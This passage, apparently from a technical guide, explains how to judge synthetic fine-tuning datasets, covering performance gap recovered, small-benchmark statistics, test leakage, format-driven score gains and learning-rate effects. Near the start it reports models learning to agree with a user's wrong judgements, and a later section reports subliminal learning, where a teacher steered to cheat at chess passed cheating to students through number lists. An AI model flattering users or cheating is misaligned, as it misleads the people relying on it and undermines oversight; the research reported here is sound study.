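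A model fitted to someone's past judgements may also learn to agree with them when they are wrong. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Suppose the retailer's owner has accepted or rejected 400 ideas for new products, and a model learns to predict those decisions. If the owner has always overrated garden furniture, the model will recommend garden furniture and the owner will think the advice is good. Testing the model on the owner's other decisions won't reveal the problem, because those decisions share the same bias. Sales figures would reveal it, so the dataset should record how each product sold as well as whether the owner accepted the idea.

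## Scoring a synthetic dataset by fine-tuning a model on it

The retailer's teacher model wrote 42,000 refund answers to train a student model, which makes them harder to judge than email drafts, which anyone can judge by reading a few. A clerk might read 200 of the answers and find no mistakes, yet the dataset could be useless if the student can already handle every request in it.

*Intrinsic measures* describe the data itself. Researchers commonly use four:

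- *Correctness* is the share of answers that pass a check, or the average rating from a judge.
- *Difficulty* is usually a model's rating of how much reasoning a question needs.
- *Diversity* is how much the examples differ from one another in wording or meaning.
- *Perplexity* is how poorly a model predicts the text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

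An *extrinsic measure* is the gain of a model trained on the data. It can conflict with intrinsic measures, which score the data itself. In the OpenThoughts experiments, keeping only verified mathematics answers made the data more reliable but did not improve the student. In the AutoSynth project, students trained with the automatic pipeline beat those trained with expert-designed pipelines on some automatic quality scores, though human raters strongly preferred the experts' versions. Bi and colleagues suggest that the scores captured qualities the raters missed. It's at least as likely that the automatic search had learned to produce whatever a model judge scores highly.

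### The test and its controls

The extrinsic test has five steps:

1. Choose a student, a number of examples and the training settings, and keep them the same for every dataset.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on each dataset.
3. Score each copy on tasks that played no part in making the data.
4. Repeat the training and the scoring with different random seeds, the numbers that determine such things as the order of the examples.
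5. Compare the results with controls.

The right control depends on what the dataset's maker claims.

| Control | What a lead over it would show |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model with a few examples in its prompt | Training did more than teach the expected form of answer |
| Student trained on as many human-written examples | The synthetic data is better than human data |
| Student trained on a random selection from the same pool | The selection method helped |
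| Student trained only on the human examples given to the generator | The generated examples added something |

Suppose a student trained on 2,000 refund answers selected from a teacher model's output gets 78% of the test refunds right. The base model gets 40% with a bare question and 70% with ten examples in its prompt. Training on 2,000 answers written by clerks gives 80%, and training on 2,000 random answers from the teacher gives 77%. The retailer could truthfully report a gain of 38 points over the bare question, but training added only eight points over the prompt with examples, and careful selection added at most one point over random answers. The strongest result is that the synthetic answers worked almost as well for training as the clerks' answers.

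The test questions should come from real use. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Gemma model on synthetic crop images modestly improved its results on other synthetic images but worsened its results on real ones. A test set made by the same generator as the training data would not have shown this decline.

### Performance gap recovered

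Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because five points may be most of the possible gain on one and very little on another. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, proposed a common scale called *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − base) / (reference − base) × 100

The reference is a well-trained model made from the same base. Kim and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the base and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference. If the base scores 40%, the reference 80% and the student 58%, the student has recovered 18 of the 40 points between the base and the reference, so its PGR is 45%. A PGR above 100% means the student beat the reference, and a negative PGR means it did worse than the base.

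The base model could not do the tasks from the question alone, so the researchers put examples in its prompt. The students and the reference received none. The examples raise the base model's score, which lowers the PGR of every student that falls short of the reference. If the base model in the worked example scored 20% without examples, using that score would raise the student's PGR from 45% to 38/60, or 63%.

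The lower figure is usually more informative. A student that learned only the expected answer format might rise from 20% to 40%. Its PGR would be 33% against the unaided base but zero against the prompted one. However, a negative PGR against the prompted base doesn't prove that training damaged the model, because the base had help that the student lacked.

On any one benchmark, the choice of base score cannot change the ranking of the students, since they are all scored against the same base and reference. It can change their ranking by average PGR across several benchmarks. A two-point error in a student's score moves its PGR by 20 percentage points if the reference leads the base by 10 points, but by only five if the lead is 40 points.

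### Six models as writers of training data

Kim and colleagues used PGR in AgoraBench, a comparison of six language models as generators of training data. It covers mathematics, programming and following instructions, and tests three ways of making data for each: inventing new examples, answering given questions, and improving existing examples. In each of the nine settings, every generator received the same prompt and produced 10,000 examples. Including further experiments, the project used 1.26 million examples and trained 99 student models.

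| Generator | Own problem-solving score | PGR, new examples | PGR, answers | PGR, improved examples | Overall PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8% | 35.2% | 6.7% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1% | 28.8% | 17.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 25.3% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 10.1% | 24.0% | −0.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 24.9% | 21.5% | −4.1% | 14.1% |
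| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 22.8% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 15.9% |

The smallest Llama generated better training data overall than the largest, although it solved far fewer problems. The researchers found no strong correlation between how well a model solves problems and how well it generates data, and concluded that problem-solving ability may not predict data-generation ability.

Their evidence for this is thin. The two best solvers in the table were also the two best generators, and the correlation between problem-solving score and overall PGR is about 0.5. With only six generators, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a real relationship. The small Llama's lead over the large one also comes entirely from one setting, inventing programming problems, where the two models' PGRs were 55.7% and 12.6%. Without that setting,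 they average 11.0% and 11.1%. The researchers trained each student with a single random seed, so it is unclear whether the difference would recur with other seeds.

By contrast, in the column for answers, where the generators all answered the same questions, their PGRs fell in exactly the same order as their problem-solving scores. Six models would line up like that by chance once in 720 times, though this is one of several patterns a reader might have noticed. Plausibly, good solvers write better answers, while inventing useful questions takes a different skill. However, *Stronger Models are Not Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Zhangchen Xu and colleagues, 2024), which also compared generators on answers, reports conflicting evidence.

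In the settings for new examples, the students trained on both the generated examples and the human-written ones that the generators had imitated. In mathematics there were 14,856 human-written examples and 10,000 generated ones, and the human-written examples came from the training sets of the same two benchmarks that the students were tested on. The main results do not include a student trained on the human-written examples alone, so the PGRs do not measure how much the generated data added. The generators can still be compared, because the human-written examples were the same for all of them.

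Fixing the number of examples also favours expensive generators. Generating 50,000 examples with GPT-4o-mini cost less than a third as much as generating 10,000 with GPT-4o, and the larger dataset produced better student models in mathematics and instruction following. For a practitioner with a fixed budget, the fairer test is to spend the same amount on each generator.

### Predicting the result without the training

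Training a student on every candidate dataset is slow, so researchers have looked for intrinsic measures that predict the outcome. Kim and colleagues combined nine measurements, including ratings of answers, difficulty, diversity, perplexity and the generator's problem-solving ability. They used principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few combined scores.

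The paper's five combined scores explain 32.5% of the variance in PGR. Five random numbers would explain about 9% of the variance in 54 results, so the scores do contain real information about PGR. The 32.5% figure comes from only six generators and one student. The paper also states that the five scores explain 93.4% of the variance in AgoraBench's results, but that figure measures how well they summarise the original measurements, not how well they predict PGR.

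Larger studies have since tested individual measures. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, fine-tuned three base models on more than 120 public datasets in over 600 training runs with standard settings. It then compared each dataset's intrinsic scores with the fine-tuning results.

| Intrinsic measure | Correlation with results in mathematics | Correlation with results in programming |
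|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 0.81 | −0.29 |
| Estimated chance that a question needs multi-step thinking | −0.69 | 0.54 |

Both correlations change sign between subjects, so a filter that improves mathematics data could make programming data worse. In mathematics, the clarity of the questions had a correlation of −0.51 with results, perhaps because the clearest questions were often the easiest.

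The figure for answer length needs careful interpretation because the project did not equalise the amount of training text. Longer answers give the student more tokens as well as more detailed reasoning. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, controlled for this by sorting examples on each measure, dividing them into low, middle and high groups with about the same number of tokens, and fine-tuning a model on each group. The best predictor was the response ratio, which reflects how much of an example is answer rather than instruction. Even this may partly reflect quantity, since developers often train only on the answer tokens.

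Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* and reached a different conclusion. Datasets with low perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger gains, and perplexity predicted gains better than answer length or similarity to the test did. But the main comparison used only ten datasets. Three were parts of FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, and training on them harmed most abilities, so a few bad datasets could have produced much of the correlation. Low perplexity also can't be enough to make data good. A model's own ordinary output has low perplexity for that model, yet training on it made Thinking Machines' Qwen model worse.

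Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, carried out over 1,300 fine-tuning runs on one Qwen model, scored each on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and fitted a statistical model that combined many measures to predict the scores. The predictions had a typical error of 3.50 points when they were based only on 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size and its share of near-duplicates. Adding measurements from the first 100 training steps reduced the error to 1.47 points.

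Those errors look small partly because the runs varied so much. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 17 points in the scores, and one run scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Such failures are easier to spot than a difference of a point or two between good datasets. The method worked well as a screening tool. When Luo and colleagues continued only the runs with a predicted score of at least 55%, they saved 58% of the computing time and kept 94.5% of the runs that actually reached that score.

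The predictor must be refitted for each base model. With 400 runs on a Llama model, its typical error was 5.02 points. It is therefore useful to a company that tests hundreds of datasets on one model, but a retailer comparing three datasets would do better to train a student on each.

Two other projects avoid relying on how good the data looks. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) tests quality measures by checking whether their scores track the results of later fine-tuning. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) starts with a model fine-tuned on real data, estimates how each synthetic example would change it, and selects those expected to improve its performance on a separate set of real examples. This method still needs a trained model and real labelled examples.

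### How large a difference must be on 30 questions

Many papers compare datasets using AIME, which has only 30 questions a year. Suppose two students, trained on different datasets, each answer the 30 questions once and get about half of them right. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or 9.1 points

The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 12.9 points. A difference of more than about twice that, 25 points, would occur by chance in only one comparison in 20, and to exceed it one student would have to answer at least eight more questions correctly than the other.

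Comparing the students question by question is more sensitive. Only the questions that exactly one student solves help show which is better. If the datasets are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to have been solved by either student. The chance that the same student solved all of them is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, for five questions and 3% for six. At the usual 5% threshold, the smallest statistically significant lead is therefore six questions, or 20 points, and only if the weaker student solves nothing that the stronger one misses. If the weaker student solves one such question, the stronger one must solve eight that the weaker one misses, a lead of seven.

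In the s1 project, the student trained on selected examples answered four more AIME questions correctly than the one trained on random examples. By this standard, that lead could easily be luck. Detecting a two-point difference from one run of each student would take about 4,800 questions.

Repeating the test reduces part of the noise. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same student's score varies between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least ten runs on small tests. The table shows some of the paper's averages for one Qwen model with seven billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on different datasets of worked solutions. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

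| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 | 38.7 ± 1.0 |
| s1.1 | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 | 80.8 ± 0.6 | 48.2 ± 1.4 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 20.3 ± 4.3 | 18.0 ± 4.8 | 84.7 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 1.1 |
| OpenThinker | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 | 55.6 ± 1.4 |
| OpenThinker2 | 53.0 ± 4.6 | 41.0 ± 5.0 | 81.6 ± 0.7 | 46.9 ± 1.3 |

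With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference between Bespoke-Stratos and s1.1 on AIME 2024 is √((4.3² + 3.2²)/10), or 1.7 points. The observed difference is only 1.3 points, so the test doesn't show which is better. OpenThinker leads Bespoke-Stratos by 10.2 points, more than four standard errors.

That calculation applies only to these 30 questions. Another year's questions might suit a different student, and more runs can't correct for that. If the difference between two students' success rates varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error from the choice of questions is 30/√30, or 5.5 points. A lead would then have to be about 11 points, or two standard errors.

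A model's score also depends on the equipment used to test it. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME score varied by up to eight points. Anyone comparing datasets should score all the student models on the same machines with the same software.

Training also adds noise. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a vision model on 1,300 synthetic images to locate objects. Over five runs, it scored 100 ± 1 on synthetic images and 43 ± 17 on real photographs, compared with 30 on the photographs before fine-tuning. If the 17 is a standard deviation, the average gain of 13 points could be due to chance. A single run might have made the same dataset look excellent or harmful.

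### Leaked questions

A student may also have seen the test questions in training. OpenDataArena traced the sources of 70 leading datasets and found that they drew on a network of 411, many of them reworked versions of one another. Big-Math-RL-Verified contained material from the benchmark Omni-MATH, and the programming dataset DeepCoder-Preview included LiveCodeBench. OpenDataArena uses both benchmarks in its rankings. Such leaks spread because other developers build new datasets from contaminated ones and may not know what is in them.

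Even a small leak of test questions into the training data can look like a useful gain. If a tenth of the test questions are in the training data, and the student's success rate on those rises from 50% to 100%, its total score rises by five points. Searching for matching text finds exact copies but can miss reworded ones. Questions written after the dataset are safer. The AIME 2025 column above is such a test for s1.1, whose original problems predate that competition, and the student's gain held up there.

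### Gains in format

Most benchmarks rely on a program to find the answer in a model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows how this can create a false gain. A base model ended one science answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model gave the same answer but put the letter in a box, a format common in mathematical writing. A scoring program that read only boxes marked the first answer wrong and the second right.

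On 500 such questions, that program reported a gain of 30.6 points. A program that recognised both forms reported a gain of 9.8 points on the same answers. Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to format. The effect nearly vanished in a pair with 32 billion parameters, whose base model already used the box when asked. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on a dataset in which every answer has the same form could inflate scores in the same way.

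Scoring errors can also penalise long answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) asked models to end with a line stating their choice, but its scoring program counted the last option mentioned anywhere. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program could mark it wrong. In one test, this error gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points.

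A tester can correct both errors without retraining by saving the models' answers and scoring them with a second program. The base model also needs a fair prompt, because a poorly worded one could lower its score and make any dataset look useful. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) found that the scores of small Qwen3 models before fine-tuning varied substantially when researchers reworded an instruction. A tester can try several wordings on questions outside the test and use the best one for the base model.

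### Losses on tasks nobody scored

Fine-tuning on a dataset can improve the tested skill and damage others. In the table above, OpenThinker2 scored 22.5 points higher than OpenThinker on AIME 2024 but 6.7 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.7 points lower on OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues say the declines were on benchmarks missing from the developers' announcement, and they blame data curation that fitted the reported tests too closely. It is strange for a model to solve more of the hardest problems but fewer of the easier ones, and a scoring fault could explain some of this pattern.

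Fine-tuning on FLAN harmed most of the abilities that Harada and colleagues measured. One exception was performance on a question-answering benchmark closely related to FLAN's contents. Anyone who had tested FLAN only on that benchmark would have recommended it.

The retailer should therefore also score its student on skills it didn't train the student for, such as answering politely or not inventing a policy. Losses in these skills may not matter if the student will only calculate refunds, but they could outweigh the gain if it will also talk to customers.

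### Current practice

*Micius-Flash* (2026), a November report on a 27-billion-parameter model for semiconductor engineering, describes how one team checks its synthetic data. Several strong models answer each knowledge question independently, and the team keeps only examples where their answers match the reference answer. The team also compiles and simulates generated hardware code, and removes picture questions that a model can answer without the picture.

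After these intrinsic checks, the team fine-tunes a model on a small scale with constant settings and tests it separately. It uses the results to judge the last batch of data and plan the next, tracing each failure to a topic in a map of semiconductor knowledge. If the topic lacks examples, the team collects or generates more, and if the examples contain mistakes, it corrects them.

The report gives no scores for these small trials and no comparison with random selection or human data. Its published results compare the finished model with its base, Qwen3.8-27B. The finished model also benefited from four specialist teachers and on-policy distillation, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of the data.

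Some of the tests are very small. The scores on PCB Agent, the team's own test of circuit-board design, are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests it has 30 tasks. Micius-Flash apparently completed 25 and its base 18. That lead is just large enough to be statistically significant if the base completed no more than one task that Micius-Flash failed. Micius-Flash led DeepSeek's model, which ranked third, by one task. In microelectronics, its eight-point gain over the base appears to be four questions out of 50.

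The evidence from all the tests together is stronger. Micius-Flash beat its base on all 25 benchmarks, including general mathematics and knowledge, which would be extremely unlikely if the training had done nothing. The size of the gain is less certain. The average on 12 hardware-coding benchmarks rose by 15.0 points, but two of them accounted for half of that rise, and the average gain on the other ten was 9.1 points. On one of the two, PyHDL-Eval, the base scored 19.6% while every other model in the comparison scored at least 35%. The base may have known little about that hardware language, or it may have written its answers in a form that the scoring program could not use. Rescoring its saved answers would help show which explanation is correct.

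## Why the score changes with the model and the training settings

The Micius-Flash team tests each batch of synthetic data in small fine-tuning runs with constant settings. This makes the batches comparable, but it only measures how well the data works for one kind of student model trained in one way. The result may not carry over to another base model, another learning rate or a much larger model.

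### Two meanings of a dataset's value

A dataset's value, or the gain in score that it produces, also depends on everything that a test holds fixed:

V(D) = P(s, λ, E + D) − P(s, λ, E)

Here, s is the student, λ is the training settings, E is any other data used in the same training, and P is the score on the target task.

The size of the gain always depends on the student. A model that already sorts 95% of the retailer's complaints correctly can gain at most five points, while one that sorts 60% correctly can gain 40. It is less clear whether the ranking of the datasets also depends on the student. If dataset A beats dataset B for every student and every sensible setting, we can call A the better dataset, at least for that task, without mentioning the student. But if A wins with one student and B with another, a dataset's value depends on the model that learns from it, and a ranking means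 little unless we say which student was used.

Most published rankings can't show which of these is true. AgoraBench, for example, reported the PGR of data from six generators, but every student started from the same Llama base model.

### A model that learned most from its own text

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, tested this with an unusually simple kind of data. They had language models write text with no prompt at all. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on about five million tokens from each of four sources. From most to least helpful, the sources were:

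1. Qwen2.5-0.5B itself.
2. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same series.
3. Qwen3-8B, a more capable model that Alibaba trained differently.
4. Llama-3.2-1B, whose text often lowered the student's scores.

The text from the strongest model ranked third, so the source model's ability doesn't explain the order. It's also unlikely that Qwen2.5-0.5B simply writes better training text than Llama. In a reverse test, Llama-3.2-1B gained no more from Qwen's text than from its own, and it did worse with Qwen's text on two benchmarks.

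Average likelihood didn't explain the order either. Harada and colleagues had found that datasets with low perplexity under the base model tended to help more. In this experiment, the Qwen student's average loss per token was almost the same on its own text (9.10) as on Llama's (9.01). Yet training on its own text improved its reasoning scores, while training on Llama's left them flat or lower.

If those losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of 8,000 to 9,000, which are so high that much of the text must have been close to gibberish. The result shows that average likelihood can't always predict usefulness, but this is weak evidence about datasets of coherent answers.

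Some of the gains were also short-lived. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the student's score rose early in training and then fell back towards its starting point. Llama gained nothing in mathematics from its own text and got worse at programming. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own text strengthens abilities it already has from pretraining, while training it on text from a very different model moves its parameters in unhelpful directions. They did not measure those directions, so this remains a hypothesis.

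### Combining the teacher's reasoning with the student's style

A practitioner usually wants to teach a student something new, which its own text can't do. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tried to keep the teacher's knowledge while making the text resemble the student's. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and the student was Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason. Their method, TESSY, has the two models write each solution together:

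1. The student starts with up to 20 tokens, which usually begin with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see".
2. A small classifier finds where the stylistic phrase ends, and the program deletes the rest.
3. The teacher continues with up to 20 tokens of substance, such as a step of an algorithm. A second classifier cuts this text where stylistic wording begins.
4. The models alternate until the reasoning is complete, and the student writes the final answer.

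The teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens. Huang and colleagues built several datasets from the same 80,000 programming questions and fine-tuned the student on each.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| Teacher's solutions | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| Student's own solutions, best of five | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| TESSY | 36.7% | 25.4% |

Whether the teacher's solutions helped depended on the student. They lowered Qwen3-8B's score on OJBench, a set of competition problems, by 10.0 points but raised the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by about 1.7. They also improved Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of Qwen3-8B from before its reasoning training, though it still scored lower than Qwen3-8B had before training on the solutions. The base version has the same architecture and size as Qwen3-8B, so the difference in earlier training was enough to determine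 whether the dataset helped or harmed the model.

Huang and colleagues also made one TESSY dataset with Qwen3-8B in the student's role and another with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and trained both models on both. Each model did worse when trained on the data made with the other, even though Qwen3-30B-A3B is the stronger of the two. On OJBench, Qwen3-8B scored 1.94 points lower and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 2.8 points lower, or about 4.5 and 6.5 of the benchmark's 232 problems. Either gap could be due to chance, but both are in the same direction.

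Style may not fully explain TESSY's success. Huang and colleagues limited answers to 40,000 tokens, and GPT-OSS often needs more. Under that limit, GPT-OSS's own solutions to OJBench scored 11 points below those the two models wrote together, and it caught up only when allowed 64,000 tokens. A student that copies the teacher's long reasoning may therefore reach the limit before it finishes an answer. Huang and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every dataset, for up to nine passes, and these settings may have suited the mixed text better than the teacher's.

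Another way to fit data to a student is to choose which questions the teacher writes. Kessler and colleagues chose questions based on the student's uncertainty. Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, used the student's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. They mapped the training examples so that similar ones were close together, and found that students did worse on questions from regions with few examples. They took two examples from opposite edges of such a region, blended them, and asked a teacher to write a new question based on both examples and the blend.

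| Student, trained on 1,000 new examples | GSM8K, random starting examples | GSM8K, examples from sparse regions |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3 8B | 76.1% | 79.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 72.5% |

Each student model has its own map, so the same dataset can have different gaps for each one. Mistral's large lead shrank to 2.3 points with 4,500 examples, which suggests that choosing questions carefully matters most when the dataset is small.

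### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The relation between teacher and student can matter even when the training text has nothing to do with the task. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers alone. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often, but only if both models came from the same base model.

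*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a useful skill can spread in this way. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters in a string of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. This teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed any examples that mentioned letters or spelling. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on the remaining answers, counted letters with 44.1% accuracy. A control copy, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

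Nobody could have found this value by reading the dataset or rating its correctness, difficulty or diversity. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. The teacher and student start with the same parameters, and learning to count letters moves the teacher's parameters in some direction. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's parameters in a similar direction, so the student gains some of the skill. Training a model with different starting parameters on the same outputs would change its parameters differently.

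Later experiments mostly support the importance of a shared base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student shared a base, the student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did in 97% of runs. This fell to 19% when the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order. Among the runs where the student exceeded every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points with a shared base and 0.8 without one.

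Training settings matter as well. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students with adapters of different sizes in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A preference for eagles passed to the students strongly with one size and weakly with another, and preferences disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. The test prompt also had a large effect. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The original model's rate was 8.9%. The paper's title overstates the finding, because Tang and colleagues saw transfer in a small model without adapters.

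These effects can be harmful. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game and trained students on lists of numbers it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Anyone who distils from a fine-tuned copy of the student's own base model should therefore test for behaviour that doesn't appear in the dataset.

### Long reasoning and small students

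The size of the student can also reverse the ranking of two datasets. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares two teachers, each with 32 billion parameters, that solved the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One wrote brief solutions, and the other wrote long reasoning in which it often reconsidered its steps. The table shows the average scores of Qwen2.5 students on five mathematics benchmarks.

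| Student's parameters | Trained on long reasoning | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Llama students showed the same reversal between three and eight billion parameters. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) also cites work by Renjie Luo and colleagues in which training on even a small amount of long reasoning made small students much worse.

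Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the experiment and also reported the students' scores from before training. In most cases, training on either dataset lowered the student's score, so the table above mostly shows which dataset did less harm.

They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. Training on either teacher's text reliably helped on ten of these, and small students did clearly better with the short solutions on only two of the ten. Small students can therefore learn from long reasoning when the teacher is much better at the task, so the reversal in mathematics doesn't hold in general.

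Li and colleagues had also recommended a mixture of one part long reasoning to four parts short solutions. It gave the three-billion-parameter student a score of 45.9, higher than either dataset alone, and a similar mixture of a large and a small teacher's solutions did almost as well. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the code updated the student's parameters after every 20 examples for the mixtures but after every two for the other datasets. With 5,000 examples and two passes, that is 500 updates compared with 5,000. When they used the same number of updates for the second mixture and the large teacher's solutions, the large teacher's solutions did at least as well. Most of the mixture's apparent advantage came from using fewer updates.

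### How a small change of learning rate reversed a ranking

Using the same training settings for two datasets can still favour one of them. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on DCLM, the dataset from the DataComp-LM competition, and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. They used two similar learning rates, both close to the best for this model. Ordinary DCLM gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

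The researchers explain such reversals by approximating what one training step does to the loss on separate validation text:

change in loss ≈ −η × a + (η²/2) × c

Here η is the learning rate. The *alignment* a measures how closely the direction that improves the model on the training data matches the direction that improves it on the validation text. The *curvature* c measures how quickly that improvement turns into overshooting as the step gets longer. Doubling the learning rate doubles the alignment term but quadruples the curvature term, so curvature matters more at higher rates.

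Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 4 and a curvature of 40, while dataset B has 3 and 20.

| Learning rate | Fall in loss with A | Fall in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | A |
| 0.08 | 0.192 | 0.176 | A |
| 0.12 | 0.192 | 0.216 | B |
| Best for each (0.10 for A, 0.15 for B) | 0.200 | 0.225 | B |

A tester who used 0.08 for both datasets would choose A, and one who used 0.12 would choose B. Both could say they had treated the datasets equally. Wang and colleagues argue that the last row is the right comparison, because a developer will tune the settings for whichever dataset it uses.

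Tuning every small test model, or proxy model, would take many more runs. The researchers instead propose training the proxies at a very low learning rate, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ rather than the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴. At such rates the curvature term almost disappears and the ranking depends on alignment.

They tested this with 23 datasets, which differed in their sources, filters and removal of duplicates. They ranked the datasets with the small GPT-2 model and again with a billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was above 0.95 when the small model used the very low learning rate. In a related test with three small models and another large one, the usual learning rates gave correlations below 0.75, and choosing a dataset from the small models'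 rankings could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25.

The formula explains why rankings reverse, but it doesn't guarantee that a very low learning rate will find the dataset that wins after tuning. In the invented example above, A scores better at the lowest rate, although B is better once each dataset has its own best rate. A very low rate should find the right dataset when the datasets have similar curvature. The researchers also proved that a low rate preserves the ranking in a simplified kind of network, if the network is wide enough. For real language models, the support comes from their experiments, which took more than 20,000 training runs.

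### Whether the remedy works for fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tested only pretraining, with models of up to a billion parameters that saw each text once. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and often repeats a small dataset several times, so their remedy may not work there.

The same problem seems to occur when models train on their own text. Alemohammad and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on text each had generated without a prompt, using two learning rates. The model with 6.9 billion parameters gained about 2.5 points on a science benchmark at 10⁻⁵ and hardly changed at 10⁻⁶. The one-billion-parameter model made modest gains at 10⁻⁶, but at 10⁻⁵ it improved and then got worse. A tester who used only the higher rate would have concluded that training on their own text helps large models and harms small ones.

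A very low learning rate is less attractive in fine-tuning. Training on 1,000 examples may involve only 200 updates, which at a hundredth of the usual rate would barely change the student, so most of its answers to the test questions would stay the same. The tester could instead measure the probability the student gives to correct answers, which responds to smaller changes, but this would favour datasets worded like the reference answers. A very low rate could also hide damage that appears only with normal training, such as the losses that Kajitsuka and colleagues found. Until someone tests this remedy in fine-tuning, it is safer to try several ordinary learning rates and compare the datasets using the best rate for each.

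### Predicting a large training run from small ones

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how often the dataset that produces the better small model also produces the better large one. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text datasets, 14 sizes from four million to one billion parameters, and three random seeds, and then compared the datasets in pairs.

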